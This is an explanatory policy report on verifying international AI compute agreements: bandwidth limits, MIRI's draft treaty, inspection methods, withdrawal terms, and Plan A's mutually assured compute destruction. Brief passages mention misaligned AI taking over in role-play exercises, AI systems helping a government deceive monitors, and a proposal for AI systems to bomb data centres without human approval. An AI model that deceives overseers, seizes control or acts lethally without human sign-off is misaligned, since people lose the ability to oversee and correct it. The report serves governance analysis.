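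The draft's 25 Gbit/s figure appears in Article II(16), which defines the clusters that states must put under monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together over a network, or if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s. The monitoring threshold of 16 H100s applies to a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so ordinary people wouldn't break the rule by accident. They also wanted a definition strict enough to make it hard to spread a training run over many small, unmonitored clusters. The figure only helps determine which chips need monitoring and doesn't limit network speeds in monitored clusters.

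Scher and Thiergart suggest a far stricter limit, which they derive from Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained mostly on groups of 128 H100s. They estimate that each group would have to send 812 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second, and receive as much. A group of that size running the finished model needs at most about 85 kilobytes of text a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

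Scher and Thiergart then allow for better training methods. If groups exchanged gradients a hundredth as often and compressed each exchange to a hundredth of its size, 13 megabytes a second would be enough. They therefore propose a limit of 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), or 125 kilobytes a second, which would make even this training about 100 times slower.

The same limit would restrict pipeline parallelism, where each group of chips handles different layers of the model and passes its results to the next group. In the paper's example, 128 groups would process 12.5 tokens (word fragments) a second. Even with hundredfold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

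Loading the Llama model through such a slow connection would take about 75 days, which would also be a nuisance for legitimate users. Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours, with cameras and inspectors checking its position. A metal enclosure could block hidden radio links. Their numbers are illustrative, and they say a real limit would need the help of AI developers.

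### What a slow link does to training

Consider a model with 100 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients take up 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. The time for one transfer depends on the link:

| Speed of the link | Where the figure comes from | Time to move 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 Gbit/s | Ports of a typical H100 server | Half a second |
| 25 Gbit/s | Scher and colleagues' definition of a cluster | 64 seconds |
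| 1 Gbit/s | Ordinary office network | 27 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | Scher and Thiergart's limit | 18.5 days |

Suppose the chips need six seconds to process a batch. With a half-second transfer after each batch, training takes 8 per cent longer than it would with instant communication. With a 64-second transfer, each round takes 70 seconds, so training takes about eleven times as long as on the fast link and the chips are idle for nine-tenths of the time. Developers can overlap some communication with the calculations, but that saves little when the transfer takes ten times as long as the work.

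The slower link makes almost no difference to inference. The same model fits into the memory of three H100s, so a single server can hold it and only text has to cross the network. Each group of 128 chips produces 85 kilobytes of text a second, so one 25 Gbit/s link could carry the text for more than 35,000 groups. Very large models are an exception because they don't fit on one server. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is too big for eight H100s at two bytes per parameter. Negotiators could therefore restrict which models a data centre can run by making the groups smaller.

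Experiments confirm that ordinary training takes much longer when the links between chips are slow. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes a test with an 800-million-parameter model on eight chips, which divided long texts between them. On links of 0.3 Gbit/s, training was more than 20 times slower than at 100 Gbit/s and would have taken over 150 days. But when the researchers compressed the data that the chips exchanged, training on the slow links was almost as fast as on the fast ones.

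### Training with fewer exchanges

That result is part of a growing body of research on training with less communication. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on many batches before sending out the total change in its weights. The method then merges the changes from all the groups into one model. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments went up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss in quality.

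If the groups in the earlier example exchange their results every 100 batches, they calculate for 600 seconds and then transfer for 64 seconds. The 25 Gbit/s link now adds about 11 per cent to the training time, whereas before it made training eleven times slower.

Companies have commercial reasons to develop distributed training. A single site may not have enough electricity for the next cluster, and in a tightly connected cluster one broken chip can stop all the others. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the consequences for AI governance, distinguishes large companies that combine several of their own data centres from volunteers who pool hardware over the internet. Companies already do the former. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two sites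 1,000 kilometres apart. These cases show that distance is not a major obstacle, but they are weak evidence about training over slow links, since companies can lay fast fibre between their own sites.

The evidence on slow links comes from smaller models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of DiLoCo in which groups of chips don't have to wait for one another. Models with up to 9 billion parameters trained this way did about as well as conventionally trained ones. After further training, a 5-billion-parameter model scored lower than its conventional counterpart on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but higher in mathematics (35.4 against 23.8).

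*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of a new training method, describes a 12-billion-parameter model that the company trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, well below the 25 Gbit/s in Scher and colleagues' definition. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, while conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s.

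The largest model in this research is Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Each participant had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained on 30 batches between exchanges, and compressed each update more than 146-fold. The model scored 67.1 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but 80.6 against 84.3 on a test of common-sense reasoning. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and trained it on different data, so the comparison shows that the method works at this size, but not exactly how much, if at all, it lowers performance.

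More recent work has reduced the traffic further. *SPICE* (2026) reports an eightfold reduction compared with a similar method, at similar quality, on a model with 7 billion total parameters.

How much efficiency developers lose depends on the number of groups. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Simple extrapolation suggests that with 10,000 groups, developers would need about six times as much computation as in a single cluster. However, Douillard, Rush and colleagues find that their method compares better with conventional training as models grow. These experiments do not show which effect would be larger in a run with thousands of groups and a very large model.

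Covenant-72B is still far from the frontier. Its training took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, roughly half of the draft's limit and a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. Training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year in scale, but Epoch AI expects it to stay behind the largest runs for the rest of the decade. It thinks this is mainly because volunteers and small companies will struggle to gather enough chips, and that bandwidth is unlikely to be the obstacle. A government that had agreed only to slow its networks would already own the chips, so this forecast offers little reassurance about a state that leaves an agreement.

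The research undermines a limit of 25 Gbit/s but not one of 1 Mbit/s. Lidin and colleagues cut the data sent by a factor of about 2,200 compared with sending two-byte gradients after every batch. Scher and Thiergart had already allowed for a factor of 10,000 when they set a limit meant to slow training a hundredfold. The remaining margin could shrink as methods improve, so Article VIII(1)(b) of Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict research on distributed training. They say that low-bandwidth cables permit inference but not training "using the algorithms of 2025". Researchers have since published newer methods, which a research ban couldn't withdraw, though it could slow further progress.

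### Reinforcement learning

The difference between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to improve models' reasoning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing.

The company Prime Intellect, for example, trained the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 in this way, using more than 800 machines or groups of machines. Epoch AI reports that producing attempts took four times as much computing as adjusting the weights, so inference made up about 80 per cent of the total. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single central cluster, which suggests that central training is still more convenient when a company has the choice.

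The chips producing the attempts mostly send out text. They also need new weights from time to time, but can use weights that are a few updates old. Their traffic therefore looks much like that of a data centre serving customers and occasionally installing a better model. A limit that blocks the exchange of gradients could leave most of the computing in such a run unaffected.

The stricter limit would still slow the transfer of model weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 20 seconds at 25 Gbit/s but nearly six days at 1 Mbit/s.

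Scher and colleagues' draft counts reinforcement learning as training and prohibits further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. But to enforce that rule, inspectors would need to know what happens to the text after it leaves the chips, which they can't learn from the speed of a cable. If reinforcement learning's share of AI development keeps growing, network limits will become less useful even if nobody finds a better way to exchange gradients.

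### How quickly a state could rebuild the network

Network equipment is cheap compared with AI chips. Epoch AI puts the price of a Broadcom Tomahawk 5 switch, which carries 51,200 Gbit/s, at about $20,000, whereas an NVL72 rack costs about $3 million. Epoch AI estimates that even a 4,800-kilometre network joining 23 data centres would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

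A rough estimate for a cluster of 100,000 H100s gives a similar result. Each of these switches has capacity for 128 ports of 400 Gbit/s. Connecting every chip to every other at full speed would take three layers of switches and about five switch ports per chip, or some 3,900 switches costing $78 million. The cluster would also need about 300,000 cables with an optical module at each end. If each module costs $500, the modules would add $300 million. The chips would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, so the state could replace the switches and modules for about an eighth of the price of the chips.

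A state rebuilding these networks would also have a choice of suppliers. Broadcom and Nvidia are the leading designers of fast switch chips, but Huawei makes its own network equipment. Several companies produce optical modules, including Coherent in the United States and Innolight in China. Other governments could try to block sales, but the state could take parts from ordinary data centres, which use much of the same equipment. Only Nvidia supplies the switches for the links inside an NVL72, so destroying these as well would be harder to reverse, particularly for China.

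How long a refit takes depends mainly on what happened to the old equipment. If the state only set its switches to a slow mode, as in Scher and Thiergart's design, it could restore full speed within hours. If it removed and stored the equipment, technicians would have to reinstall everything. If they needed ten minutes to connect and test each of the 300,000 cables, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about a month for 200 people working eight hours a day. Finding and repairing faults might bring the total to two months.

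If the state had destroyed the equipment, it would have to order replacements first. Delivery times for switches and optical modules vary with demand from AI companies, and a single large order might take from a few weeks to most of a year. A reasonable guess for the whole refit is three to twelve months. The state could start training sooner by reconnecting the cluster in stages, since the first 10,000 chips would need only a tenth of the work and could run while technicians connected the rest. The work takes place indoors, so it would probably not show up in satellite images, although a large order of parts might attract attention.

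Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that restrictions lasting decades would have to be more permanent than changes to network equipment. Their design adapts an idea from Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who discussed manufacturing chips in fixed sets. Making chips this way would build the restriction into new hardware, so that a technician couldn't remove it by changing the cables, but it wouldn't restrict the millions of chips already in use.

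Two tests would do much to settle how long this step could last. In one, a developer would train the same large model several times at different network speeds, with thousands of groups of chips, and measure how much extra computation each limit requires. Existing experiments are either too small or use too few groups to answer this. In the other, technicians would strip the network from a working cluster, and a separate team would try to get it training again as quickly as possible with parts from the open market. If the team needed only a few weeks, governments could still use network limits to make inspections easier, but they couldn't count on the limits to delay a state that had decided to leave the agreement.

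## The case for converting data centres to declared uses

Scher and colleagues treat network limits as one of several tools for keeping most AI chips running under inspection. Their draft agreement, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, is the most detailed plan of this kind. States would register their clusters and bring them into declared facilities, where inspectors would check what the chips are doing. States would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps these rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, and only the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored facilities.

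### How data centres would come under inspection

The rules would cover every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find these clusters, register them and put them in facilities it has declared to the agreement's technical body. The facilities would have to be few enough for inspectors to monitor, and easy to reach, for example within 12 hours of an airport with international flights. To move chips later, a state would have to give two weeks' notice and wait for approval.

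Most large data centres would stay where they are and keep their owners. Scher and colleagues would convert sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents by adding security and tamper-evident equipment. This would change what a data centre may do and who monitors it, but leave its hardware largely unchanged. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move their chips into bigger sites and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

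People could keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, as long as nobody linked several sets together or moved them to avoid inspection. Sixteen H100s would take years to reach the draft's training limit.

The 120-day deadline is tight. Scher and colleagues think states could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but gathering the smaller clusters could take longer because the receiving sites may need new buildings. They also consider a staged schedule, with ten days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. A staged schedule would suit a small inspectorate but give a dishonest state more time to hide chips.

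Gathering chips also has a drawback, because it makes large training runs easier. A thousand chips scattered across ten universities are of little use for such a run, but in one building they need only a network to become a cluster. Scher and colleagues instead stress that chips in a few known places are easier to watch and to disable if a state breaks the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider chips that never reach a declared site the weakest point of any such agreement. They note that Epoch AI has traced only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific buildings. It has identified the companies that own 15.7 million. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with legal powers should do much better. If states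 also track every new chip from the factory, they need to find the hidden chips only once, at the start.

A state that suspects a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the agreement's Executive Council approved the request unanimously, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, although refusing would look suspicious.

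### Which uses stay lawful

The draft regulates training much more strictly than inference:

| Use of the chips in a declared facility | Rule |
|---|---|
| Running a model that already exists | Lawful |
| Work other than AI, such as simulating the weather | Lawful |
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | Lawful without approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Lawful if American and Chinese inspectors approve it beforehand |
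| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Other training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions |

To get approval, a developer would have to show inspectors the training code and data and use only methods from an agreed list. Inspectors from either country could refuse approval. The technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model during training and halt the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also exempt some specialised projects, such as software for self-driving cars or medical technology, from the upper limit.

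By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP each. Customers could keep using all of these models, but companies could no longer replace them with much larger ones.

### How inspectors would tell the uses apart

Inspectors can make some checks without access to the chips' data. Chips in a training run exchange gradients at the same moments, so a cluster's power use tends to rise and fall regularly. When a cluster serves customers, its power use depends more on how many people are using it. Inspectors could compare power use with network traffic, and the technical body could limit bandwidth to make training easier to distinguish from serving customers.

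The technical body could also restrict the precision of the chips' arithmetic. Weather and physics simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI models run well on 16 bits or fewer. An H100 is about 15 times slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit, so a data centre whose chips could do only 64-bit arithmetic would be poor at AI but still useful to scientists.

Another method is to repeat some of the work. The operator records each job, including the model, the input and the output. Inspectors then choose jobs at random and run them again on hardware they trust. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors repeat n jobs, the chance that they miss every false record is:

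chance of missing all of them = (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of the records are false, repeating 300 jobs will expose at least one false record 95 per cent of the time, provided that a false record always fails the test. Repeating 300 jobs adds little work for a data centre that runs millions, but it can't reveal a job that the operator never recorded.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method meant to help show that nothing is missing from a data centre operator's records. The method works at the link between the data centre and the outside world, so inspectors wouldn't have to fit a device to every chip. Other methods would still be needed to establish whether the recorded jobs are lawful.

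Whether a site may train models matters a great deal for verification. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between showing that chips only run permitted models and showing that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan, would allow only inference at first and add verified training later. Lui warns against putting most of the money and political effort into inference checks, though she doesn't oppose developing them. MIRI's draft would need both kinds of check at any site that trains medium-sized models. Negotiators could make inspection easier by confining training to a few sites.

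Inference may also need closer supervision than the draft foresees, once models can do AI research themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having software scan all user prompts, model answers and tool use. Because inference needs relatively few chips, scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. It would also expose private conversations and company secrets to the scanning software. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. They expected inspection to become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments let AI advance before reaching an agreement.

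### How good the checks need to be

The technology is still being developed. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) reported on the small group of engineers working on it, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May that drew more than 100 researchers and engineers. Amodo, a company that works on such systems, calls in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* for more teams to build competing designs and for an independent group to attack them and publish the results, including failures. Governments would need that evidence before relying on any of these methods against a rival state.

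One of the few published estimates of how accurately chip use can be audited comes from a plan for AI companies rather than a treaty. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log how they use their chips and move computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. They argue that their basic auditing method wouldn't withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing, so an error of that size would leave most of the cut intact.

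The same error would be much more serious under a ban on large training runs. Six per cent of China's estimated stock is 168,000 H100-equivalents, which would pass 10^24 FLOP in about four hours if run efficiently in one cluster. A cheating state would struggle to match that efficiency because it would have to hide the work among permitted jobs at many sites. Even so, inspectors enforcing MIRI's limit would need to be far more accurate than auditors checking that a company has roughly kept its promise to slow down.

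### Switching off what inspectors can't check

Under Article VII of the draft, if the technical body can't be sufficiently sure what AI hardware is doing, the state must power it off. Inspectors or approved devices would then check continuously that it stays off. This is much easier than checking what the hardware is doing, because busy AI chips draw so much power that inspectors can learn a lot from an electricity meter without knowing anything about the software.

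Koopmanschap and Barten expect the draft's rules to be technically sufficient for declared sites, largely because the operator can cut the power to all the chips in a building from a single point if every other check fails. They don't assess legal, commercial or political obstacles, and their argument assumes that the operator obeys.

An agreement signed in late 2026 would probably have to use this fallback widely. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the verification tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once the tools were ready. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly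 every restriction milder than switching off the chips depends on verified reports of how companies use them. Without such reports, a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

Scher and colleagues are more hopeful that inspectors stationed in the data centres could keep some chips running from the start. They rely on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that secure monitoring built into the chips would take two to five years to develop. They think states that already knew where the chips were could add such features to existing chips in one or two years.

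The power-off rule is also politically weak because the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for orders to power off hardware. Either government could therefore keep a doubtful data centre running while the two argued about it.

### Why the draft keeps the chips

According to Scher and colleagues, states can prevent large-scale training by making sure either that nobody has the necessary chips or that nobody misuses them. They consider existing AI models safe, and they prefer monitoring because it would let people keep using those models.

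The economic case for conversion is strong, since replacing the world's AI chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But if the chips had to stay off for two to five years while engineers perfected the checks, the data centres would earn nothing in that time, and much of the hardware would be outdated before its owners could use it again. The benefit of conversion over destruction therefore depends on how many chips could keep working in the first few years.

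Access to chips is also a reward for joining. Members could buy and use AI chips under inspection, while the coalition would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Scher and colleagues compare this to the NPT, under which states without nuclear weapons can have nuclear materials and power stations if they accept inspections. An agreement that destroyed everyone's chips could not offer this reward. But members receive the reward in advance, so a state could build up its hardware as a member and then leave. The draft includes stricter rules for chipmaking equipment and possible caps on production to limit this risk.

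Their last reason is that they think it is feasible to track chips and check how they are used. They accept that destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time, but don't think this is clearly worth losing all the permitted uses. They also concede that if the chips survive, other countries may have too little time to stop a state that breaks out. They describe their choice as a compromise between effectiveness and political viability, and admit that it may not be the best one.

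### What a departing state must give up

Article XV lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under that convention. During those months it must help the other members ensure that it won't be able to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either send its registered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, into the control of someone the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

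The draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better. The 28-nanometre process dates from about 2011 and is common in cars and household electronics, so on a literal reading, China would have to give up much of its ordinary chip industry to leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their terms go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties.

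The clause also postpones the irreversible step, destroying working chips, until after a government has decided to leave the agreement. That is when the government has the most reason to refuse. The clusters would still be on its territory, and foreign inspectors couldn't take them away without its help. A government that wants to resume large-scale training might also expel the inspectors without giving notice.

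If the departing state is the United States or China, it also has a seat on the Executive Council. The draft doesn't suspend its vote during the notice period, so it could block a formal finding that it had broken the withdrawal terms.

One reader of the draft called the withdrawal terms undercooked. The reader asked what superpower would hand power to a body from which it could never take it back, and recalled that the Soviet Union had rejected international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War. One author replied that the terms would be the subject of much negotiation and, citing a lack of expertise, expressed little confidence in the particular wording. The author relied more on the incentives to stay. If leaders feared superintelligence, a state inside the agreement could use AI chips, while a state outside would either have no chips or risk other countries disrupting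 its AI projects, so leaving would not be very attractive.

That reply is persuasive for most countries, which depend on others for their chips, but less so for the two that would lead the coalition. China makes some of its own chips, and the United States is home to Nvidia and has great influence over the rest of the supply chain. The reply also depends on leaders still being afraid of superintelligence, but a government might leave because it had stopped being afraid or had decided that it could win.

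### The threat of force

Under Article XII, members could act against a state that withdrew and kept its chips. They would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage AI projects through cyberattacks, or seize or bomb clusters. A member with credible evidence could act without waiting for the Executive Council, which would review the action. Under Article XV, a state would still face the threat of these measures after withdrawing.

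Members would promise not to retaliate against such actions, but a state that left the agreement would no longer be bound by that promise. Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT. They cite the strikes on Iraq in 1998 and on Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 as military precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on data centres in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat is least believable against the two countries whose departure would matter most.

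### Leaving with and without chips

If two states expelled their inspectors on the same day, one with converted data centres and the other with no chips left, the first would still have working chips, electricity, cooling and staff who know the site. If the agreement had restricted the site's network, restoring it might take anywhere from hours to months. A site with 700,000 H100-equivalents, like the one Amazon built in Indiana, could then pass 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and, in three weeks, match the compute used to train Grok 4.

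The state without chips may still have its buildings and power supply, but it has to make or buy new chips before it can begin a large training run. Other governments don't need its cooperation at that point, because their inspectors watched the destruction while the state was still a willing member. If the state with converted data centres instead observed the notice period and gave up all its hardware, it would be just as far from a large training run, or further if it also gave up its chip factories. The two policies therefore differ mainly in what happens when a state refuses to cooperate.

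Conversion has one advantage over destruction during a hostile exit, because other governments know exactly where the chips are. If the chips had been destroyed, a departing state could install new ones at sites inspectors had never visited. Knowing the locations helps only governments that are willing to attack the sites within days or weeks.

Chinese negotiators would also have a reason to prefer conversion, because it would leave China less far behind in any race that might follow the agreement. If China left an agreement based on conversion, its rivals could restart their own data centres too, and the rest of the world would begin with about six times as much computing power as China. If everyone had destroyed their chips but kept their factories, the race would depend on new production. In 2026 Nvidia is expected to produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, so China would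 be much further behind unless it could buy foreign chips.

Scher and colleagues mention ways to make withdrawal harder, including switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters. They left these out of the draft to keep its deterrent measures to a minimum.

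## The case for keeping chips where a rival can disable them

The shutdown switches that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft are central to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, who have both suggested destroying chips in advance. Under Plan A, the United States and China would instead keep their chips and build many more, but each would put its new hardware where the other could disable or destroy it. They would destroy this hardware only if the deal failed.

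The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a year-by-year story, which it offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that both sides could audit. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

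Plan A slows the development of new algorithms but lets the compute stock grow, which creates a danger if the deal ends. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo imagines developers a year away from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033, with more chips and some further progress, they might be only a month away. He therefore wants both countries to lose the data centres built after the deal if it fails, leaving them with roughly the hardware they started with. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

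### Codes and foreign sites

One way to let a rival disable a country's chips is to design them to run only while they receive regular codes from that rival. American chips would need codes from China, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Either government could then shut down the other's data centres by withholding its codes, without attacking them.

The plan would also put each country's new data centres near its rival. The United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada. If the deal failed, each could send troops to the other's sites, and Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy their own chips before the troops arrived. He considers this less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles hitting data centres near Washington. He would use both technical locks and foreign sites, because some politicians distrust the locks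 and others would refuse to build abroad.

The arrangement depends heavily on staff destroying the chips before a rival can capture them. Chinese chips in Canada would run on American codes, so American troops who captured them intact could keep them running. If a country could gain working chips by ending the deal, it would have a reason to strike first. Each site would therefore need a reliable way to ruin its own chips at short notice.

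The host countries would have to agree too. Kokotajlo suggests that Mongolia might accept in return for money, part ownership or a say in how AI develops. Hosts would also gain the power to destroy the chips on their soil, and he expects hard bargaining over who else should have that power. Kyle Corbitt, a critic whom thezvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres. Kokotajlo's answer is to pick another country, but the choice is limited because the site has to be easy for the rival's forces to reach and hard for the owner's to defend.

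### Chips in cold storage

Some chips would stay outside the threat. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from July 2026 by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes a reserve in "cold storage" that matches what each country had before the deal. The shares in the reserve differ greatly from the shares in the plan's total for 2040:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
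|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

If the two countries destroyed everything outside the reserve, the United States would go from having less than twice China's compute to having ten times as much. This might persuade an American government to sign, because a collapse of the agreement would restore its lead. But it would also make China less willing to carry out its threat if the United States cheated.

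The reserve would be tiny compared with the new data centres. Forethought calculates from the plan's figures that the total stock of chips would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so the reserve would shrink to about 1 per cent and then 0.01 per cent of the total. Provided the stored chips still worked, both countries could still restart the race from where they had stopped, and they would also know any better algorithms published in the meantime. Even if both carried out the threat in full, the breakout time would be no longer than when they signed, and probably shorter. Destroying chips in advance would start to lengthen it immediately.

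### What a growing stock does to a collapse

Forethought compares the new chips to dry tinder that a city piles up while it holds back a fire. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research, build better systems and so speed up the research further. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make this process about five times faster. Two such steps make it 25 times faster and four make it about 600 times faster. If the explosion would have taken a year with the hardware of 2030, the estimate implies:

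| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | A year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 15 hours |

One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more chips can't shorten every step of research. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, researchers have to wait a week however many chips they own. The 600-fold speed-up is therefore best treated as an upper limit, but even a tenth of it would fit a year of research into about six days.

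How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. As Forethought points out, someone who considers human extinction 99 per cent likely anyway has little to lose from a faster intelligence explosion. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the new chips could cause one. More companies and countries would also become able to start one during the 2030s.

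### Whether the threat would work

For the threat to work, the injured country has to stop the cheat's chips before the explosion has run its course. With codes, the time it needs has three parts:

time until the chips stop = time to detect + time to decide + time left on the last code

In the 2040 example, a code that lasts a day could expire too late. Codes that last an hour would help, but a broken connection could then quickly halt much of a country's economy.

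To speed up detection, Kokotajlo's plan relies on "total research transparency", under which companies would publish logs of their AI research in real time so that rival companies, academics and foreign governments could spot dangerous work. Forethought doubts that monitoring would stay reliable against a government determined to deceive, especially one with millions of expert-level AI systems to help. It suggests making AI systems everywhere refuse to help with such deception. A cheating country could also copy its new models and research results to a safe place before it lost its data centres, and so begin the next race with a head start.

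The cheating country might also defend its sites, for example by flying in troops, or might have secretly disabled the locks beforehand. Forethought proposes keeping a country's armed forces well away from its own data centres. A third power would add another problem, because if only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

Forethought worries most that the injured country may choose not to act. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in nuclear deterrence might here prevent the punishment. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough, because the cheating country could rebuild them. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which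 Plan A confines to zones that the rival can easily hit. By then these zones would contain most of the physical economy.

A simple inequality shows why the growth of AI weakens the threat. Suppose a government sees a probability p that the rival's project will end in a disaster costing H, and destroying the hardware would prevent it at a cost of C. The government gains by acting only if:

p × H > C

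If losing the hardware would be a tenth as bad as the disaster, the government should act once it considers the disaster more than 10 per cent likely. If its economy comes to depend on AI so heavily that the loss would be half as bad, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and says it should be, because otherwise governments might destroy each other's chips over tariffs. He also accepts that a bluff could fail. In his example, a new American president favours AI, companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence, and other governments are uneasy but not frightened enough to act. The United States goes ahead, and the others hope it turns out well. He still prefers this to the present race, because the world would have had several years of slower progress and other governments would hold back only if they thought the risk was modest.

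That defence depends on governments judging the risk well, and he says his main concern is that regulators will judge badly. His team has run about ten role-playing exercises that began with a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of them, the players limited compute without research transparency, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over after a rapid race. Role play is weak evidence about real governments, but these exercises suggest an election could end such a deal.

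*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that no sign of an intelligence explosion would be as clear as a radar warning of incoming missiles. A government would have to rely on experts who disagree with one another. It might also disable its rival's chips for unrelated reasons, for instance if its own economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's. The critic objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before a government takes that step. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and considers even a loose arrangement safer than the status quo.

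Forethought suggests making the threat more believable by having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that broke the deal, without waiting for human approval. This would remove the temptation to do nothing. But without a clear warning signal, a false alarm could destroy much of both economies, so detection would matter even more.

### Freezing hardware first

Forethought would rather avoid building up the stock of chips, so it proposes banning new data centres and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better software. If such a deal collapsed, countries would have to build more hardware before they could race at full speed.

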